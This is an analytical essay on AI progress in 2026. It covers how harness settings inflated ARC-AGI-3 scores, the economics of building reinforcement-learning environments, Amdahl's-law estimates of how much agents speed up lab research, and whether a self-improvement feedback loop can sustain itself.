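Astra's weights were identical in both tests. In the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's version keeps that reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, summarizes the older parts.

OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with these two settings on, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Without them, Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it could no longer see its earliest moves.

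Astra's last 37 points therefore came from engineering around the model. The standard test had made a memory problem look like a learning problem, and someone who saw only the 62.7% might have concluded that the remaining points required a better algorithm. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's software with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard software. However, OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so part of the gain came from training that suits the software. A model trained differently might gain less.

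Engineering of this kind helps across games because it contains nothing about any particular game. Hand-made strategies can fail to carry over from one game to another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that software built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, makes the same distinction between general and game-specific engineering. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

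General tools can apparently do a great deal. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a 99.95% score for Opus 5 when the model can search its own game log and write small programs. But the figure is the developer's own and covers 25 games, the same number as in the public set. The public games are easier than the private ones and anyone can study them, so the result isn't comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2%.

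### Why the rise doesn't identify its cause

Different settings can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because the foundation got both results with its own minimal software. Better general reasoning could explain it. ARC Prize watched Astra turn each game into a compact private notation for objects, rules and plans, which looks like a general skill. If training on varied tasks produced that skill, the result is strong evidence for broad transfer.

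Practice on similar games could also explain much of the rise. Every developer has known the format since March and could have a model invent similar games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less effective but doesn't rule it out.

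Opus 5's results on another test fit this explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game, but he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

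*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a contest for outside teams in which entries run offline on one GPU for nine hours and all their parts must be open source. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in December. The contest uses a different set of private games, so this score is only roughly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. But a team that prepares for a known format can evidently reach a high score with a system far smaller than Astra, so a high score alone isn't evidence of general ability.

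A new algorithm is also a possible explanation, since OpenAI has published too little to rule one out. To tell the explanations apart, a developer could train two copies of a model, one without any puzzle games in its training, and compare their scores. No leading lab has published such a comparison.

### Retraining on a system's own experience

Astra normally loses what it has learned about a game when the session ends. Supporters of the labour argument would preserve this knowledge by regularly retraining the model on its own experience.

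Ordinary use produces poor data for this kind of training. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but a customer's job is done only once. That attempt also comes from an older version of the model, while the standard method relies on new attempts by the version being trained. The developer therefore has to simulate the customer's workplace so the new model can try the job again. Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, say that such simulations are costly to build and sometimes impossible for private company systems.

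Retraining also needs far more practice than a user supplies. Wang and colleagues' longest runs used up to 98,000 rollouts, or about 30 for each of their 3,315 tasks. A manager who corrects a sales report provides one example. If agents misread the correction when they turn it into practice tasks, the model practises the wrong thing many times. A model that keeps the correction in its notes can apply it straight away, and if the note is wrong, the manager can fix it the next day.

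Some information changes too often for model updates to keep up. If a company changes its discounts every two weeks and the developer updates the model every three months, the model's weights will never contain the current discounts. It is easy to keep the discounts in notes instead, but notes work less well for skills that nobody can write down, such as recognizing a good opening for a video. For those skills, a three-month wait may be acceptable if the skill stays useful for years.

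Privacy also limits retraining. To improve a shared model, a developer has to train it on one customer's experience, or on an environment modelled on that experience, and then provide the model to other customers. A hospital or a law firm may refuse to allow this. The developer could train a separate adapter for each customer, but each adapter would learn only from that customer's experience. Notes can stay in the customer's own account, but the model still reads them wherever it runs, and other customers don't benefit from them.

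Models may retain earlier skills better than critics expect. Xi and colleagues trained models in one environment after another. After training in the shop and then the crafting game, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 in the shop, compared with 86.5 before the crafting training, and did slightly better at crafting than a model trained only on crafting. After training in five environments, it performed about as well as a model trained on all five together, although it forgot more of the household and web-search tasks.

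The Llama model in the Meta study forgot much more, but training it beforehand to imitate worked examples protected the skills those examples covered. With that preparation, Sokoban practice lowered the shopping score by 11% instead of 56%. But the examples didn't include Sokoban, and the prepared model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after shopping training, while the unprepared model's score hardly changed. A developer can preserve a model's old skills by including them in later training.

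A developer that retrains a model from stored environments can test the new version on all of them before releasing it. If the model's weights changed during use instead, it might lose a skill while a customer was using it, and the customer would find out before the developer did.

### Learning during use

The most advanced products now rely on better notes. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of the session when a long session outgrows the text it can hold at once. Older versions compressed everything into a summary, which might omit the reason a fix had failed. Astra is also better than Sol at finding details in very long texts, scoring 96.3% to Sol's 73.8% on an OpenAI test with between 512,000 and a million tokens. But finding a detail is only part of learning a job. When Huang and colleagues gave a model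 written lessons from its own practice, its success rate rose by only a few points.

Some systems do change their weights during use. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this the breakthrough of the foundation's 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. The 2025 winner also used it, scoring 24% on the harder second benchmark with a model of only four billion weights. Faisal reports that the best entry on the second benchmark had reached 91.25% by December 2026, and he links the year's progress partly to this kind of adaptation.

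Test-time training needs very few examples because each puzzle comes with several solved ones, which a job seldom provides. A system can also discard the changes after each puzzle, in which case it learns quickly but doesn't retain what it learned. Cursor's autocomplete model retains what it learns, but only for one narrow skill.

Retraining and notes together could cover much of what people mean by learning on the job. Retraining suits skills that many customers need and that change slowly, while notes suit facts and procedures that somebody can write down. There is no public example of either method producing a skill that only one workplace needs and nobody can put into words, but that a new employee would learn within a few months. Patel's video editor needs this kind of skill. Patel could try to have agents build an environment from his past episodes, but its grader would have to share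 his taste.

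## What automated routine work costs and how much it speeds progress

An environment built around Patel's taste in video clips would serve only one customer, so a developer would have to consider its cost as well as whether agents could build it. The two main costs are making the tasks and running the model on them. Agents can take over making the tasks, but running the model requires the same amount of computing power whoever writes them.

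### The price of one skill

In early 2026, people who build or buy tasks told Barber and Denain that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but that was rare.

The simulated workplace costs extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the cost of a website copy at about $20,000. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Developers buy a copy once and reuse it for later models. If a $300,000 copy supports 1,000 tasks, it adds $300 to the cost of each task. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive use.

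The model then has to practise. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of computing over its lifetime. They assume that one attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50, so a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and that a developer uses the same task about five times across research and production runs. They were writing for Mechanize, which sells hand-crafted environments, and they conclude that labs should spend more on each task.

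Suppose a skill requires 1,000 tasks that cost $1,000 each to build. Construction then costs $1 million and computing costs $2.4 million, for a total of $3.4 million. If agents built every task for free, the total would fall by only 29%, to $2.4 million.

Agent labour is cheap. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their abilities, where they succeed half the time. Checking their work adds to that cost.

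Greenblatt's estimate of the computing is much lower. In 2025 he guessed that training on a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. The saving from free construction depends heavily on who is right:

| Computing per task | 1,000 tasks built by people | 1,000 tasks built for free | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (Greenblatt's low figure) | $1.01 million | $0.01 million | 99 |
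| $1,000 (his high figure) | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | 50 |
| $2,400 (Mechanize) | $3.4 million | $2.4 million | 29 |

A commenter, jsd, pointed Greenblatt to Mechanize's estimate. The two sides assume similar numbers of attempts (64 attempts five times over is 320), so they disagree mainly about the price of each attempt. Greenblatt expected many tasks to be shorter than Mechanize assumed, and thought list prices could easily be three times what companies pay for their own computing. A third of $2,400 is $800, which is within his range. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks.

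Erdil and colleagues use the list price deliberately, because a company could have sold the same chip time to customers. That price is right for a company with more demand than its chips can serve, but too high for one with spare chips.

Both estimates date from 2025, and costs have changed since. Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient too. But developers keep moving on to longer tasks, which cost more. Erdil and colleagues cite a trend in which the length of a model's attempts grows fivefold each year.

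### Why cheap tasks may matter more for coverage

Free tasks can cost more than hand-built ones if many of them are bad. On Mechanize's figures, a developer pays $3,400 for a good hand-built task, including $2,400 for computing. A free task uses the same $2,400 of computing even if it is useless for training. Free tasks are cheaper only if more than 71% of them are as useful as the hand-built ones. If computing costs $10 a task, that threshold falls to 1%.

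Cheap checks before training can improve these odds. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automatic pipeline that turns past changes to public software into practice tasks. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the original programmer's fix and all the failing tests pass after it. It kept 21,336 of 450,000 candidates, fewer than 5%. The rejected tasks cost little because no model had trained on them. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Cheap tasks of this kind remain useful where software can test them, although Mechanize had predicted that labs would increasingly abandon them.

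The supply of hand-built tasks depends largely on how many experts a developer can supervise. Suppose a developer's staff and contractors can produce 100,000 good tasks a year. Training on them at $2,400 each would cost $240 million, or just over 1% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. A developer with that budget could afford to train on ten times as many tasks but couldn't manage enough people to write them. Agents would only modestly change the cost of each skill, but they could let the developer train many more skills, including ones too obscure to justify an expert's time.

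Computing power would then become the limit. A gigawatt of it over three months might be enough for nearly a billion tasks if each takes 16 short attempts, but for fewer than two million if each takes Mechanize's 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens.

### How much faster one project gets

Chips also limit how quickly a developer can close a single gap. Suppose a project spends 50% of its time waiting for computing, 40% on routine work and 10% on judgement, such as choosing what to try next. If agents make the routine work ten times as fast, it shrinks from 40% of the original time to 4%. The project now takes 50 + 4 + 10 = 64% as long, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering:

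speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − routine share + routine share ÷ speed of routine work)

Making the routine work instant would raise the speed-up only to 1.7. Other divisions of the time give very different answers:

| Waiting for computing (%) | Routine work (%) | Judgement (%) | Speed-up if routine work is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if routine work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
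| 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Building an environment might resemble the last row, because it takes a lot of programming and only short test runs. A large training run is closer to the first row.

This model treats waiting and working as separate, but a researcher can prepare one experiment while another runs, and agents make that easier. However, if agents help every researcher launch three times as many experiments on the same chips, the queues get longer. Good routine work can also reduce waiting. If agents halved it by catching bugs early, the project in the example would go 2.6 times as fast.

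People may also change how they work to make up for some of the shortage of chips, for example by preparing smaller or better-chosen experiments. Greenblatt's formula for research speed allows for this. In the example, where everything except waiting goes 3.6 times as fast, the formula would give a speed-up of about 2.0 instead of 1.6.

How far labour can replace computing is unclear. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the main attempt to measure it inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training runs behind its products. If so, much of its research depended on access to chips.

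On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra models to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run.

### What developers measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a day spent on a fix nobody uses counts as much as a day spent finding a serious bug. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work, but OpenAI measured hours rather than output.

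The agents also needed a lot of human help. When OpenAI grouped the agents' tasks by how long each would take a person, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence comes closer to measuring progress. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had also grown. Researchers asked for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. This suggests that agents have eased a bottleneck in routine work. But OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to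 automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people.

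According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The two models may share blind spots, and outsiders can't see the records.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the figure measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If that work would otherwise take 26% of the time and Claude did it instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if the tasks it leads are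 the quick ones.

Code is the clearest example of activity growing faster than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review then became the constraint. If people can't review the extra code quickly enough, it has to wait.

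Staff estimates of their own productivity avoid this problem, but they are hard to calibrate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly four times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, but say these numbers are hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews part of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

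The companies that chose, ran and published these measures also sell the agents. OpenAI repeats its 3.1 figure in an essay about its business to illustrate how much more work customers could take on. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is more useful because it concerns the models themselves. It also comes from outside the company, though it depends on evidence Anthropic supplied.

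### Whether capabilities are rising faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, on data up to December 2025. A later Epoch estimate, on data up to 1 September 2026, is about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, a rate of about 16 points a year.

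The index rose at nearly the same rate while agents took over much more of the work. Its growth had sped up in 2024, by about 90% over the earlier trend, but that was before agents did much of the labs' research.

Ordinary growth in training computing power and algorithmic efficiency can account for this pace. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective computing power, which is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They cite growth of four to five times a year in training computing power and about three times a year in efficiency. Together these multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 each year, which should add 16 to 18 points, slightly more than the measured rise.

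AI help may still have had an effect. Research may be getting harder, and the index might have slowed without the agents. Greenblatt similarly argues that a steady trend needs growing effort to sustain it. A speedup would also take time to show up in the index. If AI help doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold each year instead of threefold, the index would rise by about seven extra points a year. After three months, the difference would be less than two points.

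METR's estimate for Anthropic can therefore be right even though the index looks steady. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so an acceleration at one company affects the index only if that company takes the lead or extends it.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Better agents could speed up the research that produces still better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could make progress accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

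return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The first factor is how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this factor is set at 1. The last factor is about 6.5, so multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra index point must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

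They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and has been increasing. The product is then about 0.59, so the loop can't sustain itself without outside inputs, but it can still add a great deal to an improvement. If these values stay constant, an improvement eventually leads to a second one 0.59 times the original's size, then a third 0.35 times the original's size, and so on, with the total approaching 2.4 times the original.

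The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the current 9% is enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. They note that OpenAI reported its coding agents' share of research computing rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return on it, and so a higher threshold.

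The 9% comes from engineers' reported productivity gains. If engineers said they were working four times as fast but were really working twice as fast, the calculation would give double the true gain per point. In July 2026, two of the economists wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. On these figures, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, so Naam's estimate of five to ten times is much more pessimistic.

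The loop could also weaken once agents have improved the parts of training that are easiest to improve. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and agents make one ten times as efficient. Total computing falls to 55% of its original level, a gain of 1.8 times, and further work on the same part can never bring the gain above 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They call the likely result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also starts to improve the harder part. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts similar friction and argues that adding agents and computing produces more and more repetition.

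Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. Agents could become much better at optimizing training code, and so improve their successors' ability to do the same, without getting much better at managing a sales team. Because this feedback loop needs only the skills used in AI research, a model could improve very quickly at those skills while many of the capability gaps that matter to employers remain, especially where good data is scarce.

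Routine work on ordinary skills does contribute to another feedback loop, which runs through revenue. A model that handles spreadsheets well attracts customers, whose payments help buy chips for experiments and training. Closing a gap in pivot-table skills may not improve an agent's ability to invent a learning algorithm, but it can help pay for the computing needed to invent one. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one inside the lab, and for now investors cover much of what AI companies spend.
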